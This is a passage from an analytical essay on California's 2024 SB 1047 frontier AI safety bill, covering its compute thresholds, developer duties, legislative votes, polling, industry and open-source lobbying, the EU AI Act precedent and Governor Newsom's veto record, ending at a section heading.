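# California's SB 1047 and what it showed about political support for regulating frontier AI

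## What the bill required and what its passage could test

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and usually among the most expensive to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Congress had passed no comparable law. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that the bill would have set a de facto national standard,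 and that this prospect prompted an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry.

### The models it covered

A developer trains an AI model by using arithmetic on large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The number of arithmetic operations roughly measures the size of a training run, and a law that applies only above a certain number has a compute threshold. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers had to make their own reasonable estimate of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training.

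The two tests coincide when one dollar buys 10^18 operations, since 10^26 operations then cost exactly $100 million. If computing gets cheaper than that, the dollar figure sets the limit. At half the price, a developer could run 2 × 10^26 operations and still stay outside the bill. California's Government Operations Agency was to reset the operations count by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but it could not change the dollar figure, which was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. The bill therefore did not cover a model that was cheap to train, however capable it was, and Newsom objected to this in his veto.

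Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, had a line of its own. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Smaller changes left the duties with the original developer, because those duties extended to derivative models: unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies whose fine-tuning stayed under the operations line. (The clause on fine-tuned copies is oddly drafted. Taken literally, it catches only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap modifications that most people would have in mind.)

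The bill's provisions on derivative models mattered most to companies that release open-weight models, often called open source in the debate. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models. Companies lose control of such a model once they release it, but the bill would have required them to consider beforehand what others might turn it into.

### What a developer had to do

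Nearly every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity also qualified. In each case, the model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

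The legal standard was reasonable care, which is familiar from American negligence law. In judging a developer's care, a court could have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. Because of the comparison with competitors, the industry's own practice would have had considerable influence on how much care was enough.

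The bill required a developer, before starting to train a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol was central to the bill. It had to describe the developer's protections, its procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer also had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and send the same copy to the state attorney general, who could ask for the full one.

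The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, a capability widely nicknamed the "kill switch". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative the developer still controlled. The requirement did not cover copies on other people's machines, so releasing open weights did not in itself breach it. Before a shutdown, the developer had to consider the risk that a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

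The developer had further obligations before making a model available to the public or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer made this judgement itself, without needing a state official's approval in advance, and was accountable for it afterwards.

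From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The state's binding rules for these audits were not due until a year later, so the first auditors might have had to work without them. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

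The bill's whistleblower protections reached further than its other provisions. A developer could not prevent or punish employees' reports to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This applied even if the model was not a covered model. "Employee" included contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

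The bill also set requirements for companies that rent out computing. The operator of a cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's resources. At full theoretical capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

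The bill let the attorney general sue to enforce these requirements. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a later one it was 30%. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only failed to complete the required paperwork, the attorney general could still seek a court order.

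A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two each. One of the governor's seats was for the open-source community and one was for the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. It would have created only a 14-person consortium to plan the cluster, and only if a later state budget funded it. Finally, the bill's requirements would not have applied where federal law preempted, or overrode, them.

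### How a California bill becomes law

California's Legislature has 40 senators and 80 Assembly members, and a bill must pass both houses. As the California Energy Commission describes the process, the Rules Committee first assigns a bill to a policy committee by subject. SB 1047 went to two policy committees in each house. Before the hearing, the committee receives a written analysis that typically lists the organisations for and against the bill. It then hears testimony and may amend the bill. Bills that cost money must also pass an Appropriations Committee before they reach the floor, where most bills need a majority of all the seats in the house, counting those of absent members. The other house repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first house must vote again.

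A bill is most likely to die in the appropriations committees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* send any bill that would cost $50,000 or more in a year to a "suspense file", where it waits for a later decision. The Assembly committee generally does the same from $150,000. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state government, counted 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session. Lawmakers voted down 25 of them, while 1,045 ended on a suspense file. The action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows that SB 1047 went onto the suspense file in each house and came off it with amendments.

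A bill that passes goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. Under the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, a bill from the end of the two-year session becomes law without a signature if the governor has not returned it by 30 September. The legislature can override a veto if two thirds of the members of each house vote for the bill again. The California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* lists the deadline for an override as 60 calendar days.

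| Vote | Votes needed | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, first passage, 21 May | 21 | 32–1 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 41 | 48–16, with 15 not voting |
| Senate, accepting the amendments, 29 August | 21 | 30–9 |
| Override in the Senate | 27 | no vote |
| Override in the Assembly | 54 | no vote |

The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a file dated 8 October, lists SB 1047 for reconsideration. The members who voted for the bill in August were enough to override the veto in the Senate but six too few in the Assembly. The shortfall hardly mattered in practice. CalMatters (2024) found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed both houses with more than two-thirds support, and the Legislature had not overridden a governor since 1979. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several Californian universities, told the outlet that an overridden governor tends to veto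 more bills, especially those of members who voted to override. A veto point, in political science, is a person or body whose refusal alone stops a bill. SB 1047 had to get past several, and the Legislature's custom of not overriding vetoes made the governor's refusal close to final.

### Four parts of political receptivity

Anyone who wanted to know whether politicians would accept regulation of frontier AI could treat the bill as an experiment. It might measure political receptivity, meaning how willing those who can pass or block a rule are to accept it, at a given time and for a given text. A campaign is an expensive way to find out, and whether it is worth the money depends partly on the value of information, meaning how much better a later decision can be expected to be because of what the people making it learned. A lesson adds little if old voting records or a cheap poll would have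 supplied it anyway. Receptivity also has several parts, and some can be favourable while others are not. Here the parts are legislators' votes, the governor's willingness, public opinion, and the strength of organised support and opposition.

SB 1047's passage alone is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because nearly every bill that gets as far as a hearing or floor vote in the California Legislature passes. In an analysis of more than a million votes since 2017, CalMatters (2024) found that Democrats in the Legislature vote "no" less than 1% of the time. Members who dislike a bill often do not vote at all, which hurts its chances as much as a "no" vote but gives less offence. Bill Essayli, a Republican Assembly member, called this "a polite 'no'". CalMatters (2026) also calculated that current legislators had broken with their party's majority in under 1% of votes since 2023, and noted that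 party leaders control committee posts and campaign money.

The dissent is more informative. In the million-vote analysis, Democrats had no recorded vote 4.5% of the time and Republicans 12%, and Republicans voted "no" 21% of the time. At those rates, an Assembly of 62 Democrats and 17 Republicans would average about five missing votes and four noes per bill. SB 1047 passed 48 to 16 with 15 missing votes, so at least 14 of the 62 Democrats did not vote for it. The comparison is rough, because the averages mix committee votes with floor votes and some of the missing members may simply have been away. Still, it suggests more reluctance in the governor's own party than the margin does.

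Legislators can also vote for a bill without much supporting it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told CalMatters that legislators are happy to let the governor kill a bill so that they don't have to vote against it. The governor's wishes can also affect whether a bill survives the legislature. According to CalMatters (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee kills hundreds of bills a year in secret, often at the request of Newsom's administration. SB 1047's survival there is therefore weak evidence about Newsom too, because his staff had a chance to have the bill stopped quietly and either did not try or did not succeed.

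A governor directly shows whether he is willing to accept a bill only at the end, when he signs or vetoes it. Newsom had been vetoing about 15% of the bills that reached him, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have put the chance of a veto at roughly one in seven. (The rate was 15.7% in 2024 and, by the count in Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, 13.4% in 2025.) The veto established that he would not accept this text in September 2024. It is weaker evidence of his views on regulation in general, since Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted" while rejecting a framework based on the size and cost of models. A veto message has several audiences, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that decided the matter. What a governor signs later is a better guide. Lawmakers usually try again in the next session, as LAist (2024) notes, often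 with a proposal tailored to avoid another veto, and comparing the two texts then helps show what he would accept.

None of this measured public opinion, for which the evidence is polling. Brice cited a YouGov poll from September 2024 in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill. The sample was national, whereas the politicians who decided the bill's fate answered to Californians. People can also support a measure that a pollster has just described to them without caring about it at an election. The percentage shows how many voters approved but not how strongly they felt, and even very broad approval can be too weak to change any legislator's vote.

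Organised support and opposition can be seen in letters, the lists that accompany committee analyses, lobbying, and the amendments that a group obtains. The lists record who took a side, but an amendment is stronger evidence of influence because the bill's author had to give something up for it. A group's position can also be hard to establish. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) presents Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Elon Musk and the AI developer Anthropic as cautious supporters. However, Brice reported that Anthropic, after successfully pressing for amendments, declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version in its letter to Newsom.

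Opponents of SB 1047 lost every floor vote, but the governor then vetoed the bill, as they had asked. This outcome is equally consistent with a powerful lobby and with a governor who would have vetoed the bill as written without any lobbying. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence beyond the vote counts.

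## What could be known before February 2024

In September 2023, in the last days of that year's session, Wiener introduced SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, which outlined the rules he meant to propose in a full bill. Anyone deciding that winter whether to back one could look up what voters, companies and the governor had already said and done.

### Voters favoured regulation but gave it little thought

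*US public opinion on AI, September 2023*, a review by the research group AI Impacts of some 28 surveys from that year, found high support for regulating AI, at similar levels among Democrats and Republicans. But fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, and the public worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI.

Results also depended heavily on the wording. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for caution about AI, asked voters to choose between slowing AI down and speeding it up, and 72% chose slowing it down. Public First, another pollster on AI Impacts' list, also offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, which 39% chose, while only 33% wanted to slow down. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) found that 51% of the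 2,444 adults surveyed supported a temporary pause on some AI development and 25% opposed it.

The survey in AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* came closest to testing Wiener's plan. On 25 and 26 October 2023, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth group that also campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,105 Californians about provisions of SB 294. Of those surveyed, 74% thought companies should have to test and certify powerful models, and 7% disagreed. On liability, 63% thought companies should be liable for harm, and 14% disagreed. While 32% agreed that regulation would drive technology companies and jobs out of the state, 68% wanted California to lead in setting rules.

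AIPI reported that preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism was "a top priority for 71% Californians". But respondents to that survey saw the priorities two at a time and picked between them, so the 71% apparently measures how often they chose that item over the one it was paired with, not how many people ranked it first.

Independent pollsters found about as much support as AIPI did, but far more opposition. According to AI Impacts, Monmouth University asked 805 people by phone in January 2023 whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. In July, YouGov put a similar question to 1,001 voters for AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, and The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports the full breakdown of answers. In California, *Broad-based, bipartisan support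 for state government action to counter threats* (DiCamillo, 2023) reported a University of California, Berkeley survey of 6,342 registered voters. The survey was about deepfakes and disinformation in elections, but it included a question on self-regulation similar to one of AIPI's.

| Poll | Question | Answer favouring regulation | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Should a federal agency regulate AI, as with drugs? | 55% | 41% |
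| AIPI, July 2023 | Should a federal agency regulate AI? | 56% | 14% |
| Berkeley, October 2023 | Can technology companies deal with these dangers without government? | 60% | 32% |
| AIPI and Encode Justice, October 2023 | Can technology executives be trusted to regulate the industry themselves? | 60% | 12% |

The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but in both pairs the favourable share is nearly the same and the opposing share is about two thirds lower in AIPI's version. In AIPI's July survey, 30% were unsure about a federal agency, whereas Monmouth's figures leave only 4% without an answer. Many people probably had no settled view, and most of them chose against when they were pressed to choose, as they would also be during an opposition campaign.

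In the Berkeley survey, 86% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the state had a responsibility to protect Californians from political deepfakes and disinformation. Among all voters, 78% thought technology companies had too much power over the laws that govern them.

Californians were more divided about AI itself. Politico's *Half of California voters worry AI is coming for their jobs* reported a mid-December Morning Consult poll of registered voters, in which 43% expected AI to affect their lives for the better and 39% for the worse. A strategist could count on majority support for mandatory testing, but had no evidence that a legislator would lose a seat by voting against it. AIPI conceded that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

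### Companies asked for regulation and lobbied against it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw a company's licence if it broke safety standards. He also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, as GeekWire (2023) reported. His proposal went further than SB 1047, which required no licence and left the decision to release a model to its developer.

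Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had been working to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. Documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests concerned changes that would have reduced the burden on OpenAI. After June 2023, then, a company's call for regulation was poor evidence of how it would respond to a particular bill.

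The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 were more specific. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September. The pledges included much of what SB 1047's safety and security protocol later covered, so a strategist could guess that companies would not object much to testing itself. But the commitments carried no penalties, and nobody could sue over a broken one. A dispute was more likely over enforcement, specifically who would judge whether the testing was good enough and who would pay if it was not.

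### A federal threshold for reporting

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the Secretary wrote a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations a second.

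SB 1047 used the executive order's figures of 10^26 and 10^20. Wiener could therefore argue that he was adopting existing federal thresholds, and companies near them were already preparing to count their operations. The order was otherwise a limited precedent, since it relied on a Korean War-era law on defence production, mainly to collect information, and created no general duty to prevent harm. The next president could also revoke it, and the election was a year away.

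The order put off a decision on open weights. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult on the subject. That period ran to late July 2024, near the end of California's legislative session, so a state bill that affected open-weight models would reach its most important votes before or just after the federal government had a position.

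### Europe's largest economies changed sides

The closest precedent for a fight over frontier models was the European Union's negotiation of the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted the act to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. By early November 2023 negotiators were working on a tiered approach, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful or widely used.

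Germany, France and Italy then made what the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) called a sudden U-turn. At a technical meeting on 9 November, opposition to any rules for foundation models was so firm that the Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. They opposed "untested norms" and a two-tier approach (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*). They proposed codes of conduct instead, which would require developers to publish model cards, short documents describing each model.

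France and Germany each had a national company to protect. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to the French start-up Mistral and to Aleph Alpha, a German developer backed by SAP and Bosch. Mistral's lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until the year before. Meyer inferred the motive from these connections without direct proof, though Taylor Wessing also attributed the change to pressure from national AI companies.

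The proposal met immediate resistance. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the Parliament could not accept the three governments' position. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) objected that codes of conduct would have no outside check or sanctions, and cited a warning that AI experts had sent to the German government on 28 November. The negotiators agreed on 8 December to keep binding rules and two tiers. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, would be presumed to pose systemic risk and be subject to extra duties.

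For a strategist in California, the most useful lesson of this episode was that opposition became decisive only at the end, after more than two years of work on the law. It came more from heads of government than from legislators. Mistral was about seven months old at the time, while California was home to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so its governor had a much larger local industry to worry about than Macron did. The European rules survived because the Parliament and other governments could hold out for them, but in California a governor's veto was in practice final.

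### Open-source developers had already objected

Open-source developers also commonly argued that a law should regulate uses of AI and leave models alone. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this argument in a July 2023 essay. He wrote that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so a law requiring such a guarantee amounts to a ban on releasing models openly. He thought the greater danger was that only a few large companies would then control the technology. On 31 October 2023, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement in which researchers and developers argued that openness lets outsiders inspect models and that rushed regulation could concentrate power.

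Some people in the movement supported rules for models. *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* set out the position of Open Future, a European group that promotes openness. The group had itself proposed a tiered approach, and argued that such rules would not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage. Opposition depended on how much a law required of someone who gives a model away. A bill that made developers responsible for derivative models was certain to meet Howard's objection, whatever its compute threshold.

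The public did not share the movement's enthusiasm for open-sourcing powerful models. When YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters in early September for AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing such models, 23% supported it and 30% took neither side. AIPI acknowledged that it had simplified the question because most respondents would not know what a model's weights are. These figures are little help in predicting the politics, because the few people who understood the question were mostly developers, investors and academics with strong opinions and good access to politicians.

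### Newsom's vetoes

Newsom had finished five years of bill-signing by the end of 2023. The official counts are as follows.

| Year | Bills that reached Newsom | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| All five years | 4,518 | 619 | 13.7% |

The figures for the last two years match those in Micheli's *Overview of 2023 Bill Actions by Governor Newsom* (2023). These veto rates were not unusual for a California governor. The Los Angeles Times column *Like Reagan, Schwarzenegger and Brown, Newsom uses veto pen* (2023) called 15% "a mediocre veto rate" and recalled that Arnold Schwarzenegger had vetoed 35% of bills in 2008, during a budget dispute.

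Newsom's reasons for vetoing bills mattered more than how often he vetoed them. KQED (2021) found that in 2021 he mostly blocked bills that cost more than the state had budgeted for, clashed with work already under way in his administration, or repeated ideas he had rejected before. The first two reasons could easily apply to a bill on frontier AI. In December 2023 the state's Legislative Analyst projected a deficit of $68 billion, which made any new office or computing cluster harder to defend. Newsom's administration was also already working on AI under an order on generative AI that he had signed on 6 September that year. State agencies had to study the technology's risks to critical infrastructure, draft rules for buying AI tools and run pilot projects. The order placed no duties on private developers, and when his office announced it, it boasted that California had 35 of the world's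 top 50 AI companies.

Newsom had also acted on earlier technology bills. In September 2023 he vetoed a bill to require human safety drivers aboard self-driving trucks, even though the Teamsters, an influential union, backed it, as Politico noted. He said the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate such trucks. *What Bills Newsom Signed and Vetoed* (He and Alexander, 2023) counted several of that year's labour vetoes as wins for business groups.

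A bill to license cryptocurrency businesses is a closer parallel. Newsom vetoed it in 2022, calling it premature while his administration was still working on the subject under his own executive order and federal action was pending. A year later he signed a revised version that gave companies more time to comply. A strategist who knew of this case could have foreseen a similar veto of an AI bill, followed by a narrower law.

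In other cases, though, Newsom was willing to regulate technology companies. In 2022 he signed a law requiring online services to design their products with children's safety in mind, over the objections of technology trade groups. In 2023 he signed the Delete Act, which lets Californians have every registered data broker erase their data with a single request. The advertising industry had fought the bill.

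### A forecast from the record

Newsom vetoed 13.7% of the 4,518 bills that reached him from 2019 to 2023, so a starting estimate for a bill's chance of becoming law once it reached him is 86%. That base rate is too high for a bill on frontier AI, because most of those bills were uncontroversial and few faced opposition from a major California industry.

A 13.7% chance of a veto corresponds to odds of 0.137 / 0.863, or about 0.16. If organised opposition from the technology industry doubles those odds, they rise to 0.32, which is a 24% chance of a veto. If it multiplies them by five, they rise to 0.79, or 44%. On this assumption, the chance of signature is roughly 55% to 75%. The range of two to five is a judgement, because no data set supplies it and the technology bills above are too few, and too heavily picked for prominence, to yield a rate.

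That range assumes that the bill reaches the governor. If a strategist also judged that it had an even chance of getting through the Legislature, the chance of it becoming law would fall to between about 28% and 38%. Once the bill reached the governor, a veto would have been more likely than a signature only if the opposition multiplied the odds of a veto by more than about six. Someone who took the European episode and the crypto veto very seriously might have chosen a factor that high. But anyone choosing the factor after September 2024 knows that the bill was vetoed, and will be tempted to pick a large one.

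Much of the remaining doubt concerned the text, since SB 294 was only an outline. Nobody could yet know how the bill would divide responsibility between a developer and the people who modified its models, or what penalties it would carry, and the strength of the opposition depended on both. It was also unclear whether companies that had promised to test their models would fight a law requiring tests or settle for amendments. Newsom had never had to decide on a bill about frontier models. He had signed the children's design law and vetoed the first crypto bill, so it was equally reasonable to guess that he would sign or veto this one.

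## The bill in the Legislature, February to August 2024

Wiener started talking to people about AI safety in March 2023, eleven months before he introduced SB 1047. That year he attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The New York Times reported that he got the idea for the bill there. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander repeats that report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and adds that someone had asked a former girlfriend of his to explain the risks of AI to a state senator. She worked out what to say in the car on the way, and heard a few months later that the senator had taken it to heart.

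Wiener represented San Francisco, so many of the people who build AI, or worry about it, were his constituents. He also had a reputation for taking up subjects that other legislators left alone. His interest is therefore poor evidence of what the average legislator thought.

Wiener's September 2023 outline, SB 294, was an intent bill with no legal force. It gave outside groups something to react to, and he used it to look for sponsors. SB 1047 had three. In Sacramento, sponsors are organisations that help the legislator carrying a bill, known as its author, to write it, and that also supply witnesses and recruit other supporters.

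### What the sponsors brought

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. The center was best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023, in which hundreds of researchers and executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Astral Codex Ten supposes that the center provided the technical expertise, and gives Hendrycks much of the credit for Musk's endorsement of the bill. Critics called Hendrycks's stake in an AI company a conflict of interest, and he gave away about $20 million in shares.

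Encode Justice, the youth group that had helped commission the October 2023 poll of Californians, brought volunteers and publicity. Late in the campaign it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, pointed out that some of these actors dismissed catastrophic risk and backed the bill because they disliked AI in general. A union worried about cloned voices and a researcher worried about engineered viruses could both sign a letter for SB 1047, so the number of endorsements does not show how many people shared the bill's purpose.

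Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, had a different aim, which was to spread the gains from AI widely. It contributed CalCompute, the plan for a public computing cluster. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, the groups made some kind of deal to combine what they each wanted. As a result, the bill included something for universities and small companies. The deal also tied a safety measure to a spending project in a year of large deficits, which may be why the final text made the cluster depend on a later budget.

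### From February to July

The bill that Wiener introduced on 7 February was stricter than the one that reached Newsom, and in places vaguer. It applied the threshold of 10^26 operations without a minimum cost, and it also covered smaller models that could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. Because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, the bill would have covered more developers each year, including some far from the frontier.

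The February text also let a developer avoid most duties by determining, before training a model, that the model would not have a "hazardous capability", the original term for the ability to enable critical harm. The developer would have to certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would also issue guidance and collect fees from the companies it oversaw.

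All six committees that considered the bill passed it: Judiciary, Governmental Organization and Appropriations in the Senate, and Privacy and Consumer Protection, Judiciary and Appropriations in the Assembly. Wiener amended the text repeatedly. This is normal for a contested bill in California, where authors often accept changes in committee to keep a bill moving.

The most important changes before August came in June, after the Senate had passed the bill. Wiener added the $100 million minimum, which addressed the complaint about falling computing costs. He also specified that a full shutdown covered only copies under the developer's control. Critics had said that the bill required a kill switch for open-weight models running on other people's machines, which no developer could have provided. Supporters answered that the bill had never required this, but the amendment made the limit clearer.

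Both changes left fewer people with reason to fear the bill but did not reduce its demands on the largest developers, who still faced a new regulator, criminal liability for false certificates and lawsuits before any harm had happened.

### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee released the bill from its suspense file on 15 August, with amendments that Wiener had accepted. The amendments changed how the state would enforce the bill, which was the part that mattered most to large companies.

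| Subject | Bill as introduced | After the August amendments | Who had pressed for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; the Government Operations Agency takes over some of its work | Anthropic |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only | Start-ups and investors |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Many industry critics, with Anthropic asking that the quality of a safety plan should count |
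| Penalties before harm | Available for violations in general | Only where harm has occurred or is an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuned models | No minimum cost | New duties only above $10 million | Start-ups and open-source developers |

The perjury clause helped the bill's opponents more than its supporters. Perjury means swearing to something one knows is false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. But the clause let opponents tell start-up founders that they could go to prison over their software. Wiener said that opponents had misrepresented the clause, but he dropped it, and the bill still let the state punish lying with fines.

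The change in the legal standard is harder to assess. "Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. Under that standard, a developer would need justified confidence that its model would not cause a catastrophe. Many developers objected that nobody knew how to justify such confidence for a general-purpose system. "Reasonable care" depends on how the developer behaved. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly for help with biological weapons, finds nothing alarming and releases it, and a terrorist then finds a method that no tester had thought of. Under a standard of care, the company can defend itself by showing that its tests were as good as a sensible developer's would have been.

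Critics argued that even reasonable care was too heavy a burden. Supporters replied that developers already owed this duty under ordinary negligence law. If the supporters were right, the new standard itself added little, and most of the bill's effect would have come from the written safety plan, its publication, the audits and the attorney general's power to sue.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it said afterwards

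Anthropic had taken the position "support if amended" in a July letter. Its main argument was that the science of AI safety was too young for the state to prescribe methods. It preferred that companies write and publish their own safety plans, and face liability if a catastrophe happened and their plan proved poor. The prospect of liability would give companies a reason to find out what good practice was.

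Anthropic therefore asked that the state act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no safety plan, failed to carry out its plan or made materially false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. It argued that the Frontier Model Division would then have so little to enforce in advance that it would have no purpose.

A serious objection to relying on liability in this field is that a fine or damages award deters a company only up to what it can pay, and the harms could exceed the value of any developer. A company close to bankruptcy, or rushing to overtake a competitor, may also give little weight to a lawsuit that would come years later, if at all. The original bill addressed this by letting the state seek penalties early. The August text was a compromise that let the attorney general still seek a court order early, but not the large penalties.

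Wiener kept the customer-identification rules for cloud companies, which Anthropic had asked him to delete, arguing that they duplicated federal requirements. (Deleting them would also have suited Amazon, which sells cloud computing and was one of Anthropic's largest investors.) Wiener said the amendments did not include all of Anthropic's proposals but that he believed they met its core concerns.

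On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill was substantially improved, "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". He added, "However, we are not certain of this", and listed remaining worries. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, so Astral Codex Ten goes too far in counting the company as having come out in support. Still, a governor who wanted to sign could have used the letter to justify it.

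The exchange showed that one company that had promised to test its models, Anthropic, would bargain over a law on testing rather than fight it, which nobody could have known in the winter of 2023. Anthropic accepted a compulsory safety plan, publication and liability, and objected mainly to state officials setting standards and imposing penalties in advance. But it was founded by people worried about AI risk and was the developer most likely to settle. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill after the amendments, so Anthropic's terms cannot be taken as representative of the industry.

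### The official count

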